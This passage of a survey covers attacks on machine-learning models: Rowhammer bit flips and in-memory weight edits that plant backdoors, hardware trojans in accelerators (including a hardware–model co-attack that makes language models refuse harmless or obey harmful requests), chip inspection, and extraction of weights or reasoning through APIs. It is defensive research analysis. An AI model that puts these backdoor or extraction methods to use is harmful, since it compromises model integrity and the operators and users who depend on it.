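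One of Roy and colleagues' tests suggests that the 90% figure overstates the flips' effect. As a defence, they kept the model's weights out of every vulnerable page in the Micron module, so hammering could not change them. ResNet-20's accuracy returned to 91%, but images with the trigger still received the attacker's label 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights, compared with 95% and 90% when the flips were present.

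ROBBIN's trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel patch on a 32-by-32 image. The attacker optimizes the patch for the network, so it fools even the honest network about half the time, as an adversarial example would. Flipping bits raises the success rate by 33 percentage points for 8-bit weights and 41 for 32-bit weights. Under Gu and colleagues' definition, which compares the backdoored network's answers with the honest network's, only this increase would count. The same comparison matters for OneFlip, whose attacker also fits the trigger to the network.

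ROBBIN also assumes that the attacker knows the weights, can run a program on the same physical machine as the model, and can control which parts of memory hold which parts of the model. The attacker must also have examined that machine's memory module beforehand. Roy and colleagues consider the attack most relevant to services that run the same model on the same machine for a long time. An attacker who is a cloud customer would have to examine the new machine's memory if their programs moved to a different machine.

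The largest network tested was ResNet-50, an image classifier. On ImageNet, the attack success rate was 97.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. The paper leaves transformers, including language models, to future work.

Keeping weights out of vulnerable pages is a workable defence if few pages are vulnerable. It would make 7.1% of the memory in the SK Hynix module unavailable for weights, but 60.9% in the Samsung one. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the worst pages, since their attack uses no more than 130 pages.

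### Models on a shared-memory graphics processor

In those tests, the networks ran on the computer's main processor. Many models run instead on a graphics processor (GPU), which in some computers is on the same chip as the main processor and shares its memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) showed that this sharing makes the GPU's models vulnerable too. The attack program runs on the main processor and flips bits in the shared memory, so the GPU reads altered weights.

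They designed the backdoors with ROBBIN's method and tested three networks, each in two formats, on an Intel desktop processor. All three classified CIFAR-10 photographs. These are the results, with accuracy and success rates in per cent.

| Network | Weights | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5 | 82.8 | 89.7 |
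| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

The attack success rate averages 88.9%. Clean accuracy averages 86.3%, about six points below that of the unmodified networks. The 8-bit VGG-16 loses almost no clean accuracy, but the 32-bit ResNet-50 loses 11 points, raising its error rate on ordinary images from 3.9% to 14.9%.

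BridgeHammer requires more of the attacker than ROBBIN does, because the attacker must follow the victim program's progress and pause it at the right moments. Linux normally lets a program pause only programs that belong to the same user, and an attacker in that position may have simpler ways to interfere with a model. The attack demonstrates that the GPU will use corrupted weights from shared memory, but it is weaker evidence of what a different user on the same machine could do.

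Operators can detect this attack by hashing the weights in memory just before the model answers its first request, but this misses any bit that flips later. Wang and colleagues built such a check, and it took 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-50, which has 24.3 mebibytes of weights. At that speed, checking a language model with 16 gigabytes of weights would take about two minutes, which is acceptable when a service starts but far too slow before every request.

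### Graphics cards and error correction

A separate graphics card has its own memory, which a program on the main processor can't hammer in this way. For GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues ran their program on the card itself, as a cloud customer can when several customers share one card. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

Flipping a single bit lowered the accuracy of each of five well-known image networks by between 56% and 80%. The weights in this test were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the flipped bit was the highest of the five exponent bits. Flipping it turns a weight of 0.75 into 49,152.

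GPUHammer makes the model fail on ordinary inputs and plants no trigger, so anyone who uses the model will soon notice. In NIST's terms, this is closer to an attack on availability than to a backdoor. It is also much easier to carry out than a backdoor. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its highest exponent bit, so an attacker can do severe damage by flipping that bit in any of a great many weights. A OneFlip attacker needs a particular kind of weight at a particular place, and eight weak cells may not include one that fits.

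Lin and colleagues assumed that the card's error correction was off. Error correction uses some memory and can slow the card down, and some cloud companies let customers disable it. After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised turning it on. In a July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company noted that the researchers had found this to work.

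Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, chosen so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the damaged block is one bit away from the original and at least three away from every other valid block, so the memory can restore it. If two bits flip, the damaged block may be equally close to several valid blocks, so the memory can only report an error. If three bits flip, the damaged block may be one bit away from a different valid block, in which case the memory changes it to the wrong data and reports nothing unusual.

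When a card had only a few flips, two were very unlikely to fall in the same small block. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) removed that protection by producing far more flips. With error correction off, four models of Nvidia workstation card produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. These included 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte block and two cases of three flips in one block.

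Lin and colleagues then turned on error correction in an A6000. Uncorrectable double flips crashed the card about once an hour, leaving it unusable until someone reset it. (The Hacker News describes a day-long test on one section of the memory, with 11 such errors and one silent corruption.) They also found that the card shut down about 10 milliseconds after a double flip was detected, and programs could still use the corrupted data during that time. They exploited these errors to gain full administrator control of the host computer.

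Lin and colleagues did not plant a backdoor in a model. Planting one with bit flips alone would be hard while error correction is on, because most double flips soon stop the card, and silent triple flips are too rare for an attacker to choose where they occur. But an attacker with full control of the computer no longer needs well-placed flips, because a program with administrator rights may be able to write new weights directly into memory.

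Error correction is still worth having because it repairs single flips. The card counts each repair, so an operator who watches the count can notice hammering in progress. The researchers advise operators to watch this count, avoid sharing a card between customers and restrict untrusted programs. Both attacks flipped bits in GDDR6, the memory in these workstation cards. Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips use a different type, high-bandwidth memory.

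### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a report on changing a model's weights in memory, with a demonstration on an Nvidia platform. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news story from Taiwan, describes two examples. In one, the researchers altered weights remotely so that a model gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help immediately. Eclypsium said the attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

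Eclypsium's report describes a different mechanism from Rowhammer. After the model's weights pass the normal checks and enter the memory of the computer or its GPU, "a sufficiently privileged component" changes them, according to the report as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The component makes an ordinary write to memory, so the attack doesn't depend on weak cells, and the attacker can choose the new values exactly.

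Many components have that power. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), memory controllers and management processors, which administrators use to control servers remotely. The easiest target is the host computer, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker would first have to take over one of these components, which is much harder than renting time on a shared machine.

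Both examples lack a sticker or code word, but the subject of a question can still act as a trigger if the altered model answers everything else normally. Eclypsium warns about such narrow changes in its report. For example, a coding model might become biased towards "selecting an unsafe dependency", which means adding insecure outside code to a program.

Eclypsium sells products that monitor hardware and firmware, so it benefits when customers worry about these attacks. It joined Nvidia's Inception programme for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025), and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with Nvidia. But 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and the basic claim is hardly in doubt, because software that can write to a model's memory can change its weights. Two altered answers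 don't show how reliably an attacker could control a model this way, or how often an attacker could get the necessary access.

Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access effectively block them. Eclypsium said the problem was not unique to Nvidia's hardware. The two positions are compatible. Access protections can keep a compromised program or device away from the model's memory, but only if the operator has turned them on and the attacker hasn't taken over the component that enforces them. Checks that stop once the model has loaded, including attestation of the software and weights at startup, can't detect later changes.

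## Hardware trojans in the chips that run neural networks

Most companies that design chips don't manufacture them. They send a layout, a file that specifies every transistor and wire, to a factory called a foundry. As Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, the designer has to trust the foundry, and everyone who handles the files on the way there, not to alter the design.

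This puts the designer in much the same position as the customer in *BadNets*. Both hand a specification to an outsider, get back something too complicated to inspect, and test it on ordinary inputs. Like a backdoored network, a hardware trojan passes those tests because they almost never produce the condition that triggers it.

A company that designed its own chip still has the layout to compare the chip against, which gives it an advantage over the customer in *BadNets*, who rarely has a backdoor-free network for comparison.

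### Who could insert a circuit

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) lists four parties who could add a trojan, often without help from the others: the designer, the vendor of a ready-made block, someone who intercepts the design files in transit, and the foundry. Vendors are on the list because chip designers buy many of the blocks in their chips ready-made, and a neural network accelerator may be one of them.

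Trojans can also be inserted through design software. *FINN-Tro* (2026) adds one while a tool called FINN is converting a trained network into a circuit. The trojan went undetected through the whole design process and worked on a real board, and the network's weights were unchanged. A counter triggers it regardless of the input, and it lowers the network's accuracy, so it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor.

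Some accelerators use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can rewire after manufacture by loading a configuration file. An attacker who can replace that file can add a trojan to a device already in use. Other accelerators use an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose wiring is permanent.

It matters to the buyer whether the trojan was added before or after the layout was final. A trojan added by the foundry makes the chip differ from the layout, but if the designer or a vendor added it, the layout already contains the trojan and the chip matches.

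### A circuit that recognises one image

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, were among the first to apply hardware trojans to neural networks. They assumed a chip with a trained network built permanently into its circuits. The attacker therefore knows all the weights, but not the training or test data, and wants the chip to misclassify one particular image.

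The method borrows from adversarial examples, but the attacker changes the outputs of neurons rather than pixels. For a given image, the attacker calculates which neurons in one layer most influence the answer and how far their outputs would have to move to change it. An added circuit recognises the values that the image produces in the previous layer and then makes those changes. For other images, the neurons work normally.

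Clements and Lao tried this on a seven-layer network that reads MNIST digits, using trigger images that look like ordinary digits. Altering an average of 0.03% of the fifth layer's 5,880 neurons, or about two, was enough to cause a wrong answer. Causing a specific wrong answer, chosen by the attacker, required altering 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. The paper's abstract gives the 0.03% figure for this harder attack, but the detailed results give it for the easier one. Both attacks worked at least 99% of the time, and neither changed any prediction on the test images.

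The trigger is one complete image, so it can't work like a sticker that turns any stop sign into a speed-limit sign. Clements and Lao calculated the changes in software and only sketched the circuits. The biggest limitation is that the attacker has to know the network when adding the trojan. Most accelerators run whatever model their owner loads, and that model often doesn't exist yet when the foundry makes the chip.

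### A trojan that waits for its backdoor

Warnecke and colleagues got around this by splitting the attack into four stages. First, an attacker adds a trojan to the accelerator's design. The trojan has room for a few weights, but the attacker leaves it empty, so the chip works as it should.

The next stage begins once the chip is in use, for example in a car that reads traffic signs. The attacker obtains a copy of the model, perhaps by extracting it from the device, and designs a backdoor that changes very few weights. The attacker then loads the changed weights into the trojan through a software update or during a visit to a workshop. Whenever the car runs the model, the trojan detects the original weights as they stream into the accelerator and replaces them with the changed ones. The attacker could put the trojan in every car and load a backdoor into only a few.

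The backdoor has to be small because the accelerator has little memory. It can't even hold a whole network, so it fetches the weights in pieces. Warnecke and colleagues therefore look for a change δ to the original weights Θ that alters as few of them as possible while meeting two conditions:

*argmax F_Θ+δ(x) = "stop"*

*argmax F_Θ+δ(x + T) = "right of way"*

Here *T* is the trigger, and *x* is any image from a small set of stop signs. The attacker doesn't need the training data. Warnecke and colleagues took 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city.

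They changed only the last layer and designed the trigger to activate one neuron strongly, much as OneFlip's attacker does. Most of the changed weights then lead to the "right of way" output.

Penalising the number of changed weights during training reduced it to two, with a trigger covering 6.25% of the image. But both changes were very large, and when software converted the weights to 8-bit integers for the accelerator, 43,739 of the integers changed. The conversion divides the range between the smallest and largest weight into 255 steps. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, each step is about 0.004. If one weight grows to 5, each step is about 0.022, and nearly all the other weights end up as different integers.

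Penalising the total size of the changes worked better. It gave seven modest changes, and quantization added no others. The number of changes depends heavily on the trigger's size. A trigger covering 4% of the image needed 63 changes and one covering 1% needed 617, so an attacker who wants a less conspicuous sticker needs a bigger trojan.

### The test on a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on an FPGA. The model was a VGG-16 network that classifies German traffic signs. Replacing seven weights gave a 90% attack success rate before quantization but a lower rate afterwards, so the researchers replaced more. With 30 replacements, the success rate on the device was 78.15%. Further replacements raised the rate only slightly, and it levelled off at about 83%.

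Accuracy on clean images stayed at around 94%, the same as for the untampered quantized model. The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and didn't slow it down.

The backdoor fails more than one time in five, so the hardware paper's abstract is generous in calling the attack reliable. By comparison, all three of BadNets' stickers succeeded more than 90% of the time on stop signs. The hardware paper's abstract also gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that figure must refer to the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights (1,024 neurons times 43 kinds of sign). The whole network has millions, so the 30 weights are a far smaller share of it.

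A more important gap is that Warnecke and colleagues didn't build a hidden way for the trojan to receive weights after the chip has left the factory. An ASIC trojan needs one, but they could load the weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. The 0.24% figure therefore leaves out a part that an attacker would need in most mass-produced chips and that someone inspecting the design might notice.

### Why a hash of the model finds nothing

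The trojan swaps the weights after they enter the accelerator, and the replacements never leave it. The model file and the copy of the weights in the computer's main memory stay unchanged. Hashing the file therefore can't expose the attack, and the check that Wang, Roy and Fei built against BridgeHammer, which hashes the copy in memory, would also find nothing. A digital signature from an honest trainer, which Gu and colleagues recommended, would still be valid.

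An owner who has the original model can run it in ordinary software and compare its outputs with the accelerator's. Warnecke and colleagues think that comparing many outputs could reveal disagreements, though it wouldn't identify the trigger. On clean images the labels will rarely differ, but the scores behind them might differ more often, because the accelerator uses the replaced weights on every image.

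The owner could also shuffle the order in which the weights enter the accelerator. This would stop the trojan, which depends on the position of its targets in the stream, but wouldn't reveal that the trojan was there.

### HAMLOCK

The trojan in *Evil from Within* supplies the whole backdoor. *HAMLOCK*, which Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. Splitting the hand-made backdoor with four white pixels this way would keep the unit that detects the pixels in the model and move the rest into the hardware.

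To build the detector, the attacker takes a neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero everywhere outside the trigger's position. The attacker then chooses the signs of the remaining weights so that the trigger produces the largest sum, and sets a bias that keeps the neuron's output below a threshold on clean images. Nothing in the model connects a high output to a wrong answer, so the model still labels an image with the trigger correctly.

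A small circuit in the chip checks whether the neuron's output has passed the threshold. If it has, another circuit adds a large amount to the score for the attacker's class. The model on its own has no backdoor by Gu and colleagues' definition, because it gives the same answers as an honestly trained network whether or not the trigger is present.

A defender might inspect the neurons in the first layer, so Amgain and colleagues made a version with three detector neurons, each in a different randomly chosen layer. The chip changes the answer only if all three pass their thresholds. These neurons don't receive the pixels directly, so the attacker needs example images to adjust them. Amgain and colleagues used 100.

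They tested both versions on MNIST, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the altered chip, one neuron gave a 100% success rate on every dataset, and three neurons gave between 93% and 100%. Without the altered chip, at most 0.6% of the triggered images received the attacker's label. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet and by less on the other datasets.

Scanning the model alone fails because many scanners search for a small pattern that makes a model give the wrong answer, and this model has no such pattern. Amgain and colleagues tried two scanners that examine whole models, and neither flagged any of their models, even with full access to the weights. Retraining doesn't help much either, since it corrects wrong answers and this model gives none when the trigger appears. The one-neuron version still had a 100% success rate after every kind of retraining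 they tried.

Moving part of the backdoor into hardware also gives the attacker more choice of trigger. In one test, the chip changed the answer only when two different patches appeared together. A circuit can also count, so the attacker could keep the backdoor inactive until the chip has processed a certain number of images. Even a buyer who guessed the trigger would then see nothing wrong during an acceptance test.

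HAMLOCK leaves one trace that the weight-swapping trojan doesn't, because HAMLOCK changes the model's weights. If a customer trains the model and sends it to a dishonest chip supplier, the supplier has to alter it before putting it on the device. The customer could detect the change by reading the weights back and comparing them with the original, but Amgain and colleagues consider this check practically impossible once the model is on the chip.

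They estimated the trojan's size and power consumption with chip-design software and didn't manufacture a chip. These are the figures for the three-neuron version, as percentages of each accelerator's size and power consumption.

| Accelerator built for | Extra area | Extra power |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 3.39 |
| ResNet-18 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 |

The added circuits are the same size in all three rows, but the overhead percentages differ because the accelerators differ in size and power use. The VGG-16 accelerator is very compact and uses only 0.7 milliwatts, compared with 187 for the ResNet-18 accelerator. The abstract's claim that the overhead is "as low as 0.01%" is true only of the largest accelerator.

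### The same split in a language model

HAMLOCK's chip raises the score of one class, which is enough to change a label but can't write a sentence. In November 2026, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) adapted the attack to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*

A single strongly activated neuron works less well as a sign of the trigger in text, where the trigger can appear anywhere and in any context. When the neuron's response was weak, the chip recognised only 79% of the triggers. When it was strong, the chip recognised 98%, but a software detector also caught most of the triggered inputs. The solution was to have the chip compare several pairs of values inside the model, so that no single value has to be unusual. The chip recognises the trigger when the first value in every pair is larger than the second, or smaller where the attacker has chosen that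 order.

To produce whole sentences, they edited the model so that it gives the attacker's response only when a few of its internal values reach levels that ordinary text never produces. When the altered chip detects the trigger, it writes in those values, and the model then generates the response. The table shows the percentage of prompts with the trigger that got the response the attacker wanted.

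| Model | Attacker's aim | Honest chip | Altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse a harmless request | 3.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse a harmless request | 9.4 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with a harmful request | 3.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with a harmful request | 0.0 | 82.0 |

In another test, the attack began when the model wrote a certain name in its answer, so a filter on the user's input would not have caught the trigger. The attack worked at least 99.7% of the time. It also made Qwen refuse 17.4% of ordinary requests, up from 10.4% on an unaltered chip, which users might well notice. Llama's refusal rate rose by only about one percentage point.

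The trojan added only four logic units and six one-bit storage cells to an FPGA accelerator that already used about 233,000 logic units. But that accelerator was built for a toy model with about 260,000 parameters, and the attack's success rates were measured in separate experiments on models with billions of parameters. Nobody has yet shown the complete attack running on one chip.

### Measuring power and timing

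Amgain, Lobo and colleagues argue that HAMLOCK's trojan is undetectable because its circuit is too small to stand out from the normal variation between chips, but they ran no hardware tests. Whether they are right depends on the kind of inspection and on who inserted the circuit.

A buyer can measure a chip's power consumption or signal timing and compare it with that of a golden chip, one known to be free of trojans. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this can typically detect trojans only if they are at least 0.01% to 0.1% of the original design's size.

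By this rule, only HAMLOCK's trojan in the ResNet-18 accelerator is clearly too small to find. In the VGG-16 accelerator, HAMLOCK's trojan is at the 0.1% mark and adds more than 3% to power consumption. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan is above the mark, at 0.24%. The rule is old and rough, and Clements and Lao warn that the differences between trojan-free chips are relatively large in newer manufacturing processes, which makes small trojans harder to find. Still, the published sizes don't justify calling these circuits undetectable.

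The need for a golden chip is a more serious obstacle. If a dishonest designer put the trojan in the layout, every chip made from that layout contains it, and the buyer has no clean chip to compare them with.

### Looking at the chip under a microscope

An inspector can also take a chip apart and photograph its circuits with a scanning electron microscope. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a large public test of this method by Puschner and colleagues. They compared four chips with their layouts, cell by cell. A cell is a small standard block that performs one logical operation. Designers choose cells from a library that comes with the manufacturing process.

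The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them secretly made 40 small changes to the layouts. The others found 37, including every change in the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips. The three they missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to test whether sharper pictures would solve the problem. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, and found all the planted changes, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed.

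But it also showed that some cells with different functions look exactly alike. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, and the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one each. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter turns 1 into 0. You couldn't tell them apart even with a better microscope image of the same kind.

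An attacker can do a lot of damage with these pairs. Dorschel and colleagues took the design of a small processor and swapped just two cells in the 28-nanometre version. The altered design treated every program as if it had the highest level of privilege. (They tested the design in simulation and didn't manufacture it.)

Designers can prevent this by not using the cells that have a lookalike. In the 28-nanometre processor design, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and the power consumption by 0.022%. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

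### Would inspection find these trojans?

A foundry that added HAMLOCK's circuit to a clean layout would run a considerable risk of being caught. Someone who checks each cell can find a circuit even if it is small compared with the whole chip, and Puschner and colleagues' method found single swapped cells among hundreds of thousands. HAMLOCK needs new cells and new wires. Dorschel and colleagues' processor attack needed only two swaps because it has no trigger, and they expect adding one would take many more. The weight-swapping trojan is larger still because it has to store the replacement weights.

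Inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample, which could miss a trojan that the foundry put in just part of a batch. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells were harder to tell apart in the 28-nanometre library than in the older ones, and they expect the trend to continue. Leading AI accelerators have features much smaller than those in the 28-nanometre library. Photographing an FPGA would not help, because its trojan is in the configuration file, which the supplier may have encrypted.

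Comparing a chip with its layout can't reveal a trojan inserted by the designer or the vendor of a ready-made block, because the layout already contains it. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the layout is trustworthy. If it isn't, an inspector has to reconstruct the circuit and work out what each part is for, without knowing what a clean version would look like. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice, even for a state that has to check many chips. Their trojan could come from such a vendor, so this view seems justified, although they didn't test it.

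### How likely such an attack is

These attacks need far more access than posting poisoned documents or uploading a model. The weight-swapping attacker has to get a circuit into the chip's design or manufacture, then reach individual devices years later to copy the model and load the backdoor. Warnecke and colleagues think only states and large multinational companies could manage this, and they name military and aerospace systems as likely targets. HAMLOCK's attacker has to control both the chip and the model that goes on it, but doesn't have to return to the device. That is realistic for a supplier hired to put a customer's model on a custom chip, and much less so for anyone else.

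HAMLOCK covers only specialised accelerators for small devices such as cameras, cars and sensors. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues explicitly exclude general-purpose processors and graphics processors (GPUs), so their results don't apply to the GPUs that run most large models in data centres.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, which changes only the model and needs no trojan in the chip. It relies on slight differences in how GPUs round numbers. The attacker adjusts the model so that one chosen input lies almost exactly on the border between two answers, and the rounding on a particular type of GPU then pushes it across.

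In the HAMLOCK paper, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues cite two documented examples as evidence for the threat of hardware trojans, but neither involves a neural network. One is a backdoor in an FPGA used by the military, which Skorobogatov and Woods reported in 2012. The other is a weakness in a Cisco security module, which researchers exploited by altering an FPGA's configuration. The Cisco example shows that someone could tamper with such a chip, not that a manufacturer hid a circuit in one. For AI accelerators, the paper acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents".

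## Model extraction: stealing a model without changing it

In Warnecke and colleagues' attack, the attacker needs a copy of the model a car runs before designing a backdoor for the trojan in the car's chip. Making such a copy without permission is called model extraction. Most people who do it want the copy itself, either to have a model that someone else paid to train or to study it for weaknesses. Extraction breaches confidentiality but not integrity, because the victim's model produces the same outputs after the theft as before.

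There is little evidence of hardware trojans in AI accelerators, but AI companies say that competitors are copying their models by collecting many millions of the models' answers.

### Solving for the weights

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can sometimes calculate its weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed this for services that let customers query a model over the internet. Amazon, Google and others returned a probability with each answer, and an attacker can use these probabilities to calculate the weights of a logistic model.

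A logistic model with two inputs computes

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))*

which rearranges to

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b*

The left side is called the log-odds. The attacker chose the inputs and can see *p*, so each answer gives a linear equation with three unknowns. Three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer *p* | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
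| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 |

The bias is therefore −1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now compute the service's output without querying it. For the input (1, 1), the log-odds are 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the service would return a probability of 0.5.

Extracting a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues extracted their two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They also trained a digit reader in their own account on Amazon's live service, then extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

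A service can make this harder by giving less precise answers. If it rounded the three probabilities to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, the attacker would get a bias of −0.85 and weights of 1.69 and −1.35. If it answered only yes or no, the attacker would have to search for inputs at which the answer changes. With *x₂* at 0, the answer changes at *x₁* = 0.5, so *w₁* = −2*b*. With *x₁* at 0, it changes at *x₂* = −1, so *w₂* = *b*. The attacker can reproduce every yes-or-no answer from these ratios and the knowledge of which side is "yes". Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on services of this kind matched the target model's answers on more than 99% of inputs, but took up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used probabilities.

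### Approximate copies of deep networks

Hidden layers make the equations nonlinear. Tramèr and colleagues tried to solve them for a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 unknown numbers. The copy agreed with the victim on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. The software searches for weights that reproduce the victim's answers, and these may differ from the original weights. Even a copy that always agrees can have its weights in a different order, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output.

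*SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of how attackers reverse-engineer neural networks through hardware, reports that exact extraction methods for deeper networks exist but usually stop at two or three layers. Large language models are even harder to extract because they are far bigger and their inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount to see how the output responds.

Attackers therefore usually train a copy on the victim's answers:

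*Θ_copy = arg min_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), F_victim(xᵢ))*

This is the ordinary training formula with the victim's answer in place of the correct label. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

An approximate copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how well it does the task, or by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the victim model. If the victim classifies a smudged 7 as a 1, an accurate copy outputs 7 and a faithful copy outputs 1. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, but one who plans to attack the victim needs fidelity, because the attack exploits the victim's peculiarities. A backdoor is one of those peculiarities, so a copy can be very accurate and still lack it.

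### One layer of a production model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered exact information about the weights of commercial language models, but only for the last layer. That layer turns *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the scores can't vary independently.

In a toy model with two internal numbers and three tokens, the scores for three different prompts might be (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). The third score is always the sum of the first two, so only two scores vary freely and *h* must be 2. For a real model, the attacker collects more than *h* lists of scores and counts the independent directions with standard linear algebra. The same calculation gives the last layer's weights, multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. The attacker can't determine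 that matrix from the outputs alone, because the rest of the model could compensate for it.

No service published all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. A large bias *B* pushed four chosen tokens into the top five, beside a reference token *R* that the attacker left alone. If *y* is the log-probability that the service returned and *z* is the original score, then for each chosen token *i*

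*zᵢ − z_R = (yᵢ − B) − y_R*

By repeating this four tokens at a time, the attacker gets the whole list.

Extracting the last layer cost about $4 in queries for OpenAI's ada model and about $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only *h*, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them to keep secret. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. The large campaigns since then have targeted the models' abilities instead of their weights.

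### Large-scale distillation in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

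Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it from resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Any single request looked harmless, but the campaigns were recognizable because they sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability, such as programming or using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

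DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished response. A copy trained on that reasoning as well can learn much more than one trained on the response alone. Other requests had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The two counts may overlap. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account per day. The February campaigns had averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total.

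OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models on 30 September. According to *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators wanted protected reasoning, the internal record that a model produces while working on a task and that OpenAI withholds from users. They got it by manipulating their conversations with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

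In November, OpenAI announced defences against attempts to extract its models' reasoning. In its internal tests, the attacks it tried succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The defences don't protect the final answers, which customers pay to see and a competitor can still train on.

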